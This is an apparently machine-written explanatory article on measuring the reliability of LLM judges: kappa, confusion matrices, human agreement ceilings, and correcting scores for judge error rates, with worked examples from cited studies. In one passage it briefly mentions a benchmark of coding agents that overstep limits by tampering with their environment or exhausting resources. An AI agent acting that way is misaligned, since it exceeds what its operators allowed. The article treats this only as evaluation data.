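# Diagnostics that should accompany an LLM judge's score before anyone acts on it

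## What an LLM judge's score is and what gets claimed from it

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other AI systems in place of human raters. People use its scores to rank systems on public leaderboards, to help decide whether to release a new version, and to select training data for later models.

An LLM judge gives a verdict on each item, which can be a grade, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers. Evaluators combine many verdicts on one system into a score, such as a pass rate or a win rate. Most readers see only the score and conclude from it that one system is better than another, or good enough to use. Such a conclusion is an overclaim if it goes further than the verdicts support. Evaluators can guard against overclaims by reporting diagnostics with the score. A diagnostic is a measurement of the judge or the scoring procedure that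 shows which claims the score can support.

### How a score is made

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks AI systems on work tasks from 44 occupations. In November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating had a 95% interval of about ±25 points. On the usual Elo convention, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a nine-point lead means the first system should win about 51% of its direct comparisons with the second. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, but calling it the best of the three is an overclaim, even before considering whether the judge is reliable.

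Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* documents the steps between a system's work and a score like 1866. First, the system produces answers. On GDPval-AA, it gets 220 tasks, a computing environment and up to 250 turns per task, and it submits files. The evaluator writes a prompt for the judge that contains the task, the answer and grading instructions, often with a rubric that lists the criteria. Evaluators differ on what belongs in this prompt. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the full task instructions, while Harvey gives its own judge only the task's title.

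The evaluator then sends the prompt to a particular judge model at particular settings, and the model replies in text. Ordinary code parses the reply to extract the verdict. Some replies are malformed, so the evaluator needs a rule for missing verdicts. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis accepts the grading of a task only when every criterion has a verdict.

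The next step is to aggregate the verdicts, and the method used can change the score a great deal. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria over 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and the firm computes two numbers from the same verdicts. Mean Pass is the average share of criteria that each attempt meets. All-pass, the headline number, is the share of attempts that meet every criterion. If a system met each criterion with probability 0.95, independently of the others, its Mean Pass would be 95% and its All-pass would be about 0.95 to the power of 13, or 51%.

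The leaderboard may then convert the result again. On AA-Briefcase, another of the firm's benchmarks, a system's rating enters the overall Intelligence Index as (rating − 500) / 2000, with a weight of 15%. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, which runs from 0 to 100.

### Three judging formats

In the simplest format, the judge grades one answer at a time. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, works this way. The judge receives the question, the system's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Its instructions allow a small margin for numbers, so if the reference for the boiling point of ethanol were 78.4 °C, an answer of 78.3 °C should pass. They also forbid the judge to solve the problem itself, so an error in the reference answer carries over into the verdict.

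GDPval-AA has the judge compare two answers instead. One of its tasks asks for a one-page stage plot for a touring band of five. The evaluator randomly labels two systems' files Submission A and Submission B, and the judge picks the better plot. This verdict is relative, so a plot can win even if both leave out the drummer's microphone.

The third format is a list of criteria, each of which the answer passes or fails. If a criterion for a contract summary is "gives the notice period as 60 days", a summary that gives 30 days fails it but may pass all the others. Each of Harvey's legal tasks has between 44 and 90 criteria. A list makes the verdict specific, but it doesn't test for anything its criteria omit. The GDP.pdf judge does not see the source document, so it will miss any invented figure that no criterion mentions. In Harvey's own preference studies, human experts flagged hallucinations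 as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses, and Artificial Analysis has since added a separate hallucination check to its version of the benchmark.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory, recur in discussions of LLM judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains both through measurement error, the difference between an observed score and the concept it should represent. Reliability concerns random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, and validity concerns systematic error, or bias.

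Consider a bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 73 each time. The scale is as reliable as a scale can be, and every reading is wrong. Fifty more readings would not help, because averaging shrinks only the random part of the error:

reading = true weight + bias + noise

The difference between two people's readings equals the difference between their true weights, plus the difference between the biases in those readings, plus noise. If the scale adds 3 kg to everyone, the biases cancel and the comparison is right. But if the scale reads 3 kg high only on carpet, and one person stands on carpet and the other on tiles, the comparison is off by 3 kg however often they repeat it.

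A judge that is too generous to every system may still rank them well, but one that rewards long answers will favor a system that writes more. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar bias in a study of language models that worked as a team. The study meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but its judge flagged any incompatible statement, so an agent that merely reported a teammate's error could be marked down for hallucinating. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the failure when scored in the original way, so a better judge would not have fixed it. The gap between what the study meant to count and what the judge flagged also correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise.

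*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. The verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the quality being measured, and change when a minimal edit alters that quality. Grading the same answers twice tests neither condition.

### When the judge changes and the answers do not

A score depends on the answers, but also on the prompt, the judge, the parser and the aggregation rule. Changing any of the last four can change the score even if every answer stays the same. So a reader who sees a system's score rise from 71 to 75 needs other evidence to rule out these causes before concluding that the system improved.

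A benchmark's judge can change for routine reasons. Artificial Analysis replaced the judges of several benchmarks during 2026, in two cases after the previous model was deprecated. In August, it changed the judge for Humanity's Last Exam, the parent of HLE-Diamond, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna. The firm warns that its GDP.pdf scores are not directly comparable with those of Surge AI, which created the benchmark, because the two companies use different judges and feed in the documents differently.

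An audit from July 2026 named the problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity and treated it as an issue of measurement validity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, identify the audit as the closest work to their own. The auditors tested eight judges along two upgrade paths, one through the Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and the other through successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. The judges evaluated paired answers from four datasets with gold labels, which are reference verdicts that let the auditors mark each judge right or wrong. The auditors also tried juries and debates between judges.

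Because neighbouring judges saw the same items, the auditors could compare them with McNemar's test, which ignores items that both judges got right or both got wrong and checks whether the rest split evenly between the two. If, out of 500 items, the newer judge gets 40 right that the older one got wrong, and 30 wrong that the older one got right, accuracy rises by two percentage points. The test statistic is (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30), or about 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The auditors also applied Holm's correction, which raises that threshold when many tests are run together.

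No judge won on every dataset. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found that judges changed rank between benchmarks. The auditors found only one upgrade that produced a robust gain, Qwen3's step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release significantly improved on its predecessor. The audit covered two model families and a handful of prompts, which is too few to establish a general rule for choosing a judge. A non-significant difference between two judges also doesn't make them interchangeable. In the invented example above, 70 of the 500 verdicts changed between right and wrong while accuracy barely moved.

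Accuracy is also a coarse way to describe what a replacement does. Zhang and Yang gave the same machine-learning research proposals and the same prompts to an older and a newer version of three open-weight judges. They model a judge's score for a proposal as

s = g(w · z + b)

where z stands for the judge's assessments of separate qualities such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight on each quality, b for an offset, and g for the step that turns the total into a grade. If only b moves, all the scores shift and the order of the proposals survives, so recalibration can repair the damage. If w moves, some proposals trade places, and no rescaling of the old scores will recover the new order. If g goes flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same grade and there is nothing left to recalibrate.

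Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in grading about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of its top-30% selection differed from version 3.1's. Its average had moved 0.45 standard deviations towards leniency, which would look like a modest shift on a dashboard. Reading its explanations would not have exposed the fault either, since it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. The scores became less uniform when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, and the problem did not occur when the same model reviewed code. Calling Mistral-Small 3.2 a bad judge would therefore be an overclaim, because it failed with one prompt on one kind of material.

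Two scores can be on different scales even when the judge has the same name. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026), in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, used LLM judges to grade 17 slide decks for corporate and investment banking on a 100-point rubric. Claude Sonnet gave one round of decks an average of 86.8 and marked five of them ready to send. When Sonnet graded the same files five days later, the average was 73.8 and it marked none ready to send. The researchers could not identify the cause. The settings, the tools or the model version behind the name may have differed.

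The same study gives a reason not to discard scores altogether, because a broad improvement showed up whichever judge was grading. Eight judges from six model families graded the first and seventh rounds of development, and all scored the seventh higher, by 5.6 to 13.9 points. However, the smallest gain was not statistically significant, and the judges may share preferences that bankers do not. The later changes between rounds are weaker evidence because they stayed within about three points, roughly what Gibert and colleagues estimate that regrading unchanged decks can produce.

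An extra measurement can help show whether a change in score came from the product or the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a team that sees its product's average score fall. The team may discard a healthy version if it rolls the product back, or ship a real regression if it blames the judge. Li proposes having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes to the product cannot affect these items, so a shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels points to the judge. In Li's main test, which silently switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, the method flagged the judge in all 60 runs and never flagged the product.

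### Common claims and the diagnostics that test them

Each claim a reader might draw from a score needs its own test. Li's fixed items, for example, test whether the judge has changed, but not whether two judges make the same mistakes or whether a judge measures accuracy as well as it measures fluency.

| Claim | Diagnostic that tests it |
|---|---|
| "People would agree" | Agreement between the judge's verdicts and human gold labels, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance |
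| "A beats B by three points" | The judge's error rates on good and bad answers, and the margin that remains after correcting for them |
| "The result is stable" | Test-retest reliability: how often the judge repeats its verdict on the same item |
| "A is better on every dimension" | Reliability on each dimension of the rubric separately |
| "It does not matter who judged" | Same-family lift: the extra support a system gets from a judge by its own developer |
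| "Several judges concur" | Error correlation: how far the judges are wrong on the same items |
| "The score reflects quality" | Control items: answers built so that the correct verdict is known in advance |

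## Agreement with human labels

The usual argument for trusting an LLM judge is that it agrees with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and 58 expert-level human graders which of two chatbots had answered a question better. GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. The question set, MT-Bench, became a standard test for judges.

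A high rate of agreement with human labels does not by itself show that the judge's ranking of systems can replace a ranking by people, because a judge can reach that rate without telling good answers from bad.

### The confusion matrix and Cohen's kappa

To check a judge, evaluators give it items that people have already labeled and count the four possible outcomes in a confusion matrix.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
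|---|---|---|
| People pass | a | b |
| People fail | c | d |

Raw agreement, also called exact match, is the share of the n items on which both sides give the same verdict:

p_o = (a + d) / n

Suppose people consider 90 of 100 answers good, and a judge passes all 100. Then a is 90, c is 10 and the other two cells are 0. The judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers, even though it passed all 10 bad ones.

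Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement, p_e, is what the two sides would reach if each kept its own pass rate but handed out its verdicts at random:

p_e = (people's pass rate × judge's pass rate) + (people's fail rate × judge's fail rate)

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0. A second judge that passes 85 of the 90 good answers and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones also agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, but its chance agreement is 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44.

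On graded scales, raw agreement can make a judge look worse than it is, because it counts a small disagreement the same as a large one. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the human label on a five-level score for 66.7% of items but was within one level on 98.5%, and its weighted kappa was 0.84.

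### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

The largest comparison of the two measures comes from *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons and expert preferences; JudgeBench, with 350 items that have objectively correct verdicts; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Further runs tested whether the judges gave the same verdict each time and whether they favored answers in one position.

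On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. The table shows six of them, with each judge's rank by kappa in parentheses.

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
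| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 0.38 (21) | 0.37 (16) | 0.80 (15) |

Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement on a benchmark with three balanced labels: first answer better, second answer better, and tie. The arithmetic does not bear this out. Three equally common labels put chance agreement at one third, and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Two equally common labels would give 0.70. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how much chance agreement a pair of figures implies:

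p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

Raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48 imply chance agreement of 71%. Chance agreement is that high only when one label covers more than four fifths of the items, so the labels are far from balanced.

The more likely explanation is that the two figures describe different items. The study's raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while its definition of kappa mentions no such exclusion. Zheng and colleagues published GPT-4's agreement both ways, at 85% without ties and 66% with them. Corrected for chance, these become kappas of about 0.70 and 0.49, and the second is almost exactly the figure in the newer study. On these numbers, including ties lowers agreement by 19 points and the chance correction lowers it by another 17, so ties account for roughly half of the gap. This is only an estimate, because the 2023 figures also count GPT-4's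 verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places.

The RewardBench results support this reading. The benchmark has two labels and no ties, and the researchers randomized which answer came first, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa should be close to 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time, which predicts a kappa of 0.89, close to the reported 0.88. With balanced pairs, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. This gap averages about 10 points on RewardBench because the judges made few errors there.

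Calculating chance agreement from raw agreement and kappa is also a quick way to check other papers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of one category dominating. Those figures imply a chance agreement of 51%, about what two equally common labels produce.

None of this undermines the advice to report kappa, but "chance inflates agreement by 34 to 41 points" would itself be an overclaim.

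The ranks use kappa alone, so the changes in rank don't depend on how the study treated ties in raw agreement. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three throughout. Some of this movement is noise, because all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench. Neighboring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, while sampling error on 2,391 independent comparisons would be about ±0.03. But noise cannot explain Llama's fall on JudgeBench, where it scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. MT-Bench measures agreement with preferences and JudgeBench measures agreement with correct answers, and a judge can be good at one and poor at the other. The researchers also suppressed or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, which may have hurt some judges more than others.

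### When one label dominates

Kappa has a well-known weakness of its own. Take a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, it agrees with people 90% of the time and has a kappa of 0.80. If 95% of the answers are good, it still agrees 90% of the time, but its kappa drops to 0.43. For 1,000 answers, the second case looks like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
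|---|---|---|
| People pass (950) | 855 | 95 |
| People fail (50) | 5 | 45 |

The same judge gets a different kappa in the two cases because the mix of answers differs, an effect known as the kappa paradox. As one label becomes more common, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100%, and a few errors are enough to bring the judge's observed agreement down to that level, where kappa is zero.

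RewardBench is an extreme case because its standard loader always puts the better answer first, so the correct label never varies. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, and any judge that makes a mistake gets a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues therefore had to randomize the order of the answers.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on violations that involve reading files. On two rare violations, tampering with the environment and exhausting resources, it scored −0.01 and −0.02 despite high raw agreement. The paper attributes this to the kappa paradox, but that explains only part of the result, because class imbalance can push kappa towards zero but not below it. Kappa is negative only when the judge flags true violations less often than it flags clean runs. Suppose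 that 2 of 100 runs contain a violation, and the judge misses both and flags two clean runs instead. It agrees with people 96% of the time but has a kappa of −0.02. Two violations are too few to tell whether the judge is bad at detecting them or missed these two by chance.

Some researchers use other coefficients instead of kappa. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured agreement between two human annotators with PABAK and Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement when labels are skewed. With two labels, PABAK is raw agreement rescaled to 2p_o − 1, and would be 0.80 for the judge that passes everything. AC1 would be 0.89 for that judge, because it assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. Both coefficients avoid the paradox, but they are also high for a judge that always chooses the majority label, which is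 the behavior kappa is designed to detect.

A better remedy is to print the confusion matrix next to kappa. The table above shows that the judge passed 5 of 50 bad answers and failed 95 of 950 good ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which no agreement coefficient measures.

### Five coefficients that are one number

Evaluators sometimes add correlation coefficients to raw agreement and kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that on pass/fail verdicts, five common ones are the same number. Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient all equal

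φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Pearson's correlation reduces to this formula when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. With only two distinct values, ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Kendall's tau-b takes the number of pairs of answers that the judge and people put in the same order (ad), subtracts the number they put in opposite orders (bc), and divides by a correction for ties, which is the formula's denominator. Phi and the Matthews coefficient are two names for the formula itself. If all five equal 0.50, they give an evaluator no more evidence than one of them would.

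On graded scores, however, the coefficients can differ. Most of the papers with several correlations in Rao and Callison-Burch's survey of 24 used graded scores, so the redundancy is mainly a problem for teams that keep reporting several correlations when they switch to pass/fail criteria.

Kappa does add something. It can be written with the same ad − bc on top, but it has a different denominator:

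κ = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

Kappa equals phi when the judge's pass rate matches people's, and is otherwise closer to zero. For the 1,000 answers above, phi is 0.50 and kappa is 0.43, because the judge passes 86% of the answers and people pass 95%. A gap between the coefficients shows that the pass rates differ, but not which is higher. Swapping b and c turns a strict judge into a lenient one without changing either coefficient, which is another reason to publish the matrix.

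### Abstentions and coverage

The formulas so far assume that every item gets a pass or a fail. Many judges can also abstain when they cannot assess an item, and human graders sometimes do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 items in which people and the judge each abstain on 20, but both abstain on only 10. Three common ways to handle the abstentions give three different results.

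| Treatment of abstentions | Question it answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either side abstains | Do they agree when both commit to a verdict? | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count an abstention as a fail | Do they agree on which answers pass? | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | Do they also agree on which items to leave undecided? | 60% | 0.37 |

A team deciding which answers to release automatically needs the second row. A team that sends undecided items to a human reviewer needs the third, because it also has to know whether the judge abstains on the right items. If a report doesn't explain how it treated abstentions, its agreement figure could be any of the three.

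Dropping items carries the greatest risk of overstating agreement, because judges may abstain on the hard ones. Suppose one judge gives verdicts on all 1,000 items and gets 850 right, while another gives verdicts on only the 600 easiest and gets 570 right. The second judge has 95% agreement and the first has 85%, although the second gives 280 fewer correct verdicts. Reporting coverage, the share of items on which the judge gives a usable verdict, would show that the first judge covered 100% of the items and the second only 60%. Replies that the parser cannot read also lower coverage.

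An agreement figure should also account for the judge's ties, because leaving them out can hide a failure to detect real differences in quality. When Zhao and colleagues gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations, the judges stopped preferring worse answers just because they displayed more sources. But they also began to declare ties between answers where human annotators saw a moderate difference in quality. A tie is right for two equivalent answers and reasonable where people are split, but here the judges no longer detected a real difference.

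### The human ceiling

A judge's kappa means little without the human ceiling, which is the agreement among people on the same items. The kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is an example. With ties included, two of the human graders in the Zheng study agreed 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45, so the judges in the newer study agreed with people roughly as well as people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, reports both kinds of agreement. Its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

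A judge can exceed the ceiling set by agreement between humans. If two graders each give the consensus verdict on 90% of pass/fail items and err independently, they agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that always gives the consensus verdict agrees with each of them 90% of the time. So GPT-4 may have reached 85% agreement with people, against 81% among people, just by being more consistent than the graders, without understanding the answers better.

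Low agreement among human labelers can also point to a problem with the instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the three researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that divided the humans. When the team clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose both among the humans and between humans and models. If the human-human and human-judge kappas are both low, rewriting the rubric may help more than changing the judge.

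Evaluators often pool several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, which hides how much the raters disagreed and therefore how closely a judge could match them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed three software engineering benchmarks that had kept the individual ratings. In one of them, six volunteers scored how well each of 400 commit messages described a code change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. Pooled labels don't distinguish those messages from the ones the volunteers disagreed on.

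Pooling also favors the judge in this comparison. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single person is. On a code readability benchmark with nine student raters, the judge scored 0.28 against the pooled label and the students scored 0.23 against each other on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that handles more than two raters. To give the students the same advantage, He et al. then compared each one with the median of the other eight, and the human figure rose to 0.40. This was higher than the judge's score, but with only 124 code snippets the difference was not statistically significant.

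Judges can look especially good on the items people dispute most because of how those items are chosen. Selecting items because certain raters disagree on them guarantees that those raters will look bad, and anyone who had no part in the selection will look better. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43, but a held-out human put in the judge's place also beat the remaining raters, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

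A stricter test is whether the judge could replace one of the human graders. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tried this on German law exams, where experts differ widely. Three blind reviewers graded each solution out of 100, and their highest and lowest grades were 23.9 points apart on average. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail. The study then took the grade from the person who had set each task as the reference and counted how many of five reviewers the judge matched or beat, with a small allowance in the judge's favor. It matched or beat three on solutions written by humans and none on solutions written by language models. With 45 solutions and five reviewers, both results are uncertain. Still, anyone grading AI systems should not assume that agreement measured on human work will carry over.

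### Which people, and which ranking

A judge's agreement with human labels also depends on who did the labeling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that had each been rated by a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. The same judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

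Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the rest of the panel's, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended on the news article and hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had written the summary. Such labels are consistent but useless for ranking the systems, and a high human ceiling would not have revealed this. The study covers one dataset and can't establish which panel was right. The experts also saw each other's scores before their final round, which the crowdworkers did not.

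Even when the right people supply the labels, agreement on individual items is a poor guide to agreement on rankings. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 11 language models and two simple text-matching rules marked trivia answers from nine systems. Some judges agreed with human markers on more than 90% of answers but still gave a system a score more than 10 points away from the human one. A rule that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, yet it ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did because its errors affected them in similar ways. However, the systems ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which made the order easy to recover.

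Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and humans agreed almost every time when one chatbot was far stronger than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were close. The 85% figure averages over both situations, but people who consult a ranking are often choosing between systems of similar strength.

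## How the judge's errors shift scores and rankings

If a judge passes 72% of a system's answers, it is tempting to report that the system is right 72% of the time. That is an overclaim unless the judge's mistakes happen to cancel out. Two rates from the confusion matrix describe these mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If a system's true pass rate is t, its observed pass rate will on average be

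p = t × Se + (1 − t) × (1 − Sp)

The first product is the good answers that pass, and the second is the bad answers that slip through.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 as its main example, and shows that this judge overstates every true rate below 75% and understates every rate above it. A system that is right 20% of the time gets an observed rate of 42%, one that is right 70% of the time gets 72%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 87%.

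Solving the formula for t gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

t = (p + Sp − 1) / J, where J = Se + Sp − 1

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. With the judge above, an observed 72% means a true rate of 70%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90, the same 72% would mean a true rate of 77.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it would mean 89%.

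### How the worse system can lead

If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

p_A − p_B = J × (t_A − t_B)

The judge's errors shrink every true gap to J times its size. With a J of 0.6, a five-point lead looks like a three-point lead, so "B beats A by three points" would understate B's advantage. The order stays the same as long as J is positive.

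Since J cannot exceed 1, equal error rates never enlarge a gap between pass rates. With graded scores, a judge can also exaggerate a gap. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one human rater scored 20 pairs of code, each made up of a decompiler's raw output and a version cleaned up by a language model. Both nearly always preferred the cleaned-up version, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mostly because the two disagreed about the raw output. Comparing only the rankings would have missed this disagreement, though one rater and 20 pairs are not enough to show who was wrong.

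A judge whose error rates differ between two systems can reverse their ranking. In the invented example below, the judge passes 30% of system B's bad answers and 10% of system A's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Observed pass rate | 69.5% | 72.25% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 66.0% | 69.7% |
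| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 70% | 65% |

System B is five points worse than the other system, but the judge scores it almost three points higher. The judge's raw agreement with people would still be 90% across the two systems, so that figure wouldn't reveal the ranking error.

The pooled correction uses a specificity of 0.80, which an evaluator would get from a labeled set with equal numbers of bad answers from A and B. Because it applies the same formula to both observed rates and J is positive, it cannot change their order. It also divides the gap, which is already in the wrong direction, by 0.75, widening it from 2.75 to 3.7 points. Restoring the true order requires separate error rates for A and B.

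Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive how far such a borrowed correction misses. If Se₀, Sp₀ and J₀ come from the labeled set, and Se and Sp are the judge's actual rates on the system, the corrected score is off by

[t × (Se − Se₀) + (1 − t) × (Sp₀ − Sp)] / J₀

In the example, the judge's error is −4.0 points for A and +4.7 points for B. These errors differ by 8.7 points, which is more than A's true five-point lead, so the judge ranks B above A.

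A much smaller difference in error rates can reverse a ranking when systems are close. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a product change that raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, but its sensitivity is three points lower on the new one. The measured pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 points, even though the true rate rises by two. Testing on more items would not correct this error.

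A judge's error rates can differ for many reasons. For instance, it may favor systems from its own model family or score long answers less accurately than short ones.

### Estimating the error rates from labeled answers

In practice, nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have graded. They put the estimates into the standard correction and compute a confidence interval that reflects the limited number of test answers and the limited number of labels. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

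√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J

where n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set.

Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 72% of 1,000 test answers, and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad answers. Ignoring the judge's errors gives an interval of 72% ± 2.8 points. Correcting for them changes it to 70% ± 9.4 points. Even unlimited test answers would only reduce the margin to ± 8.2 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration labels.

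The corrected 95% intervals are wider than the intervals around the raw score, but they are more reliable. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The raw intervals almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors nearly cancel.

Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but that figure is easy to misapply. Their example has an observed pass rate of 30%, which is what this judge would give a system that is never right. A pass rate cannot be negative, so they cut the interval off at zero, which removes about half its width. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the formula above gives about 540 labels for the same width.

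The researchers also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels, the intervals for six models contained the true win rate in at least 95% of trials. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, while the top two models were only about six points apart.

A correction can also make a ranking worse. The table shows how often, over 100 random splits of the data, raw and corrected scores ranked all six models in the same order as users' votes.

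| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

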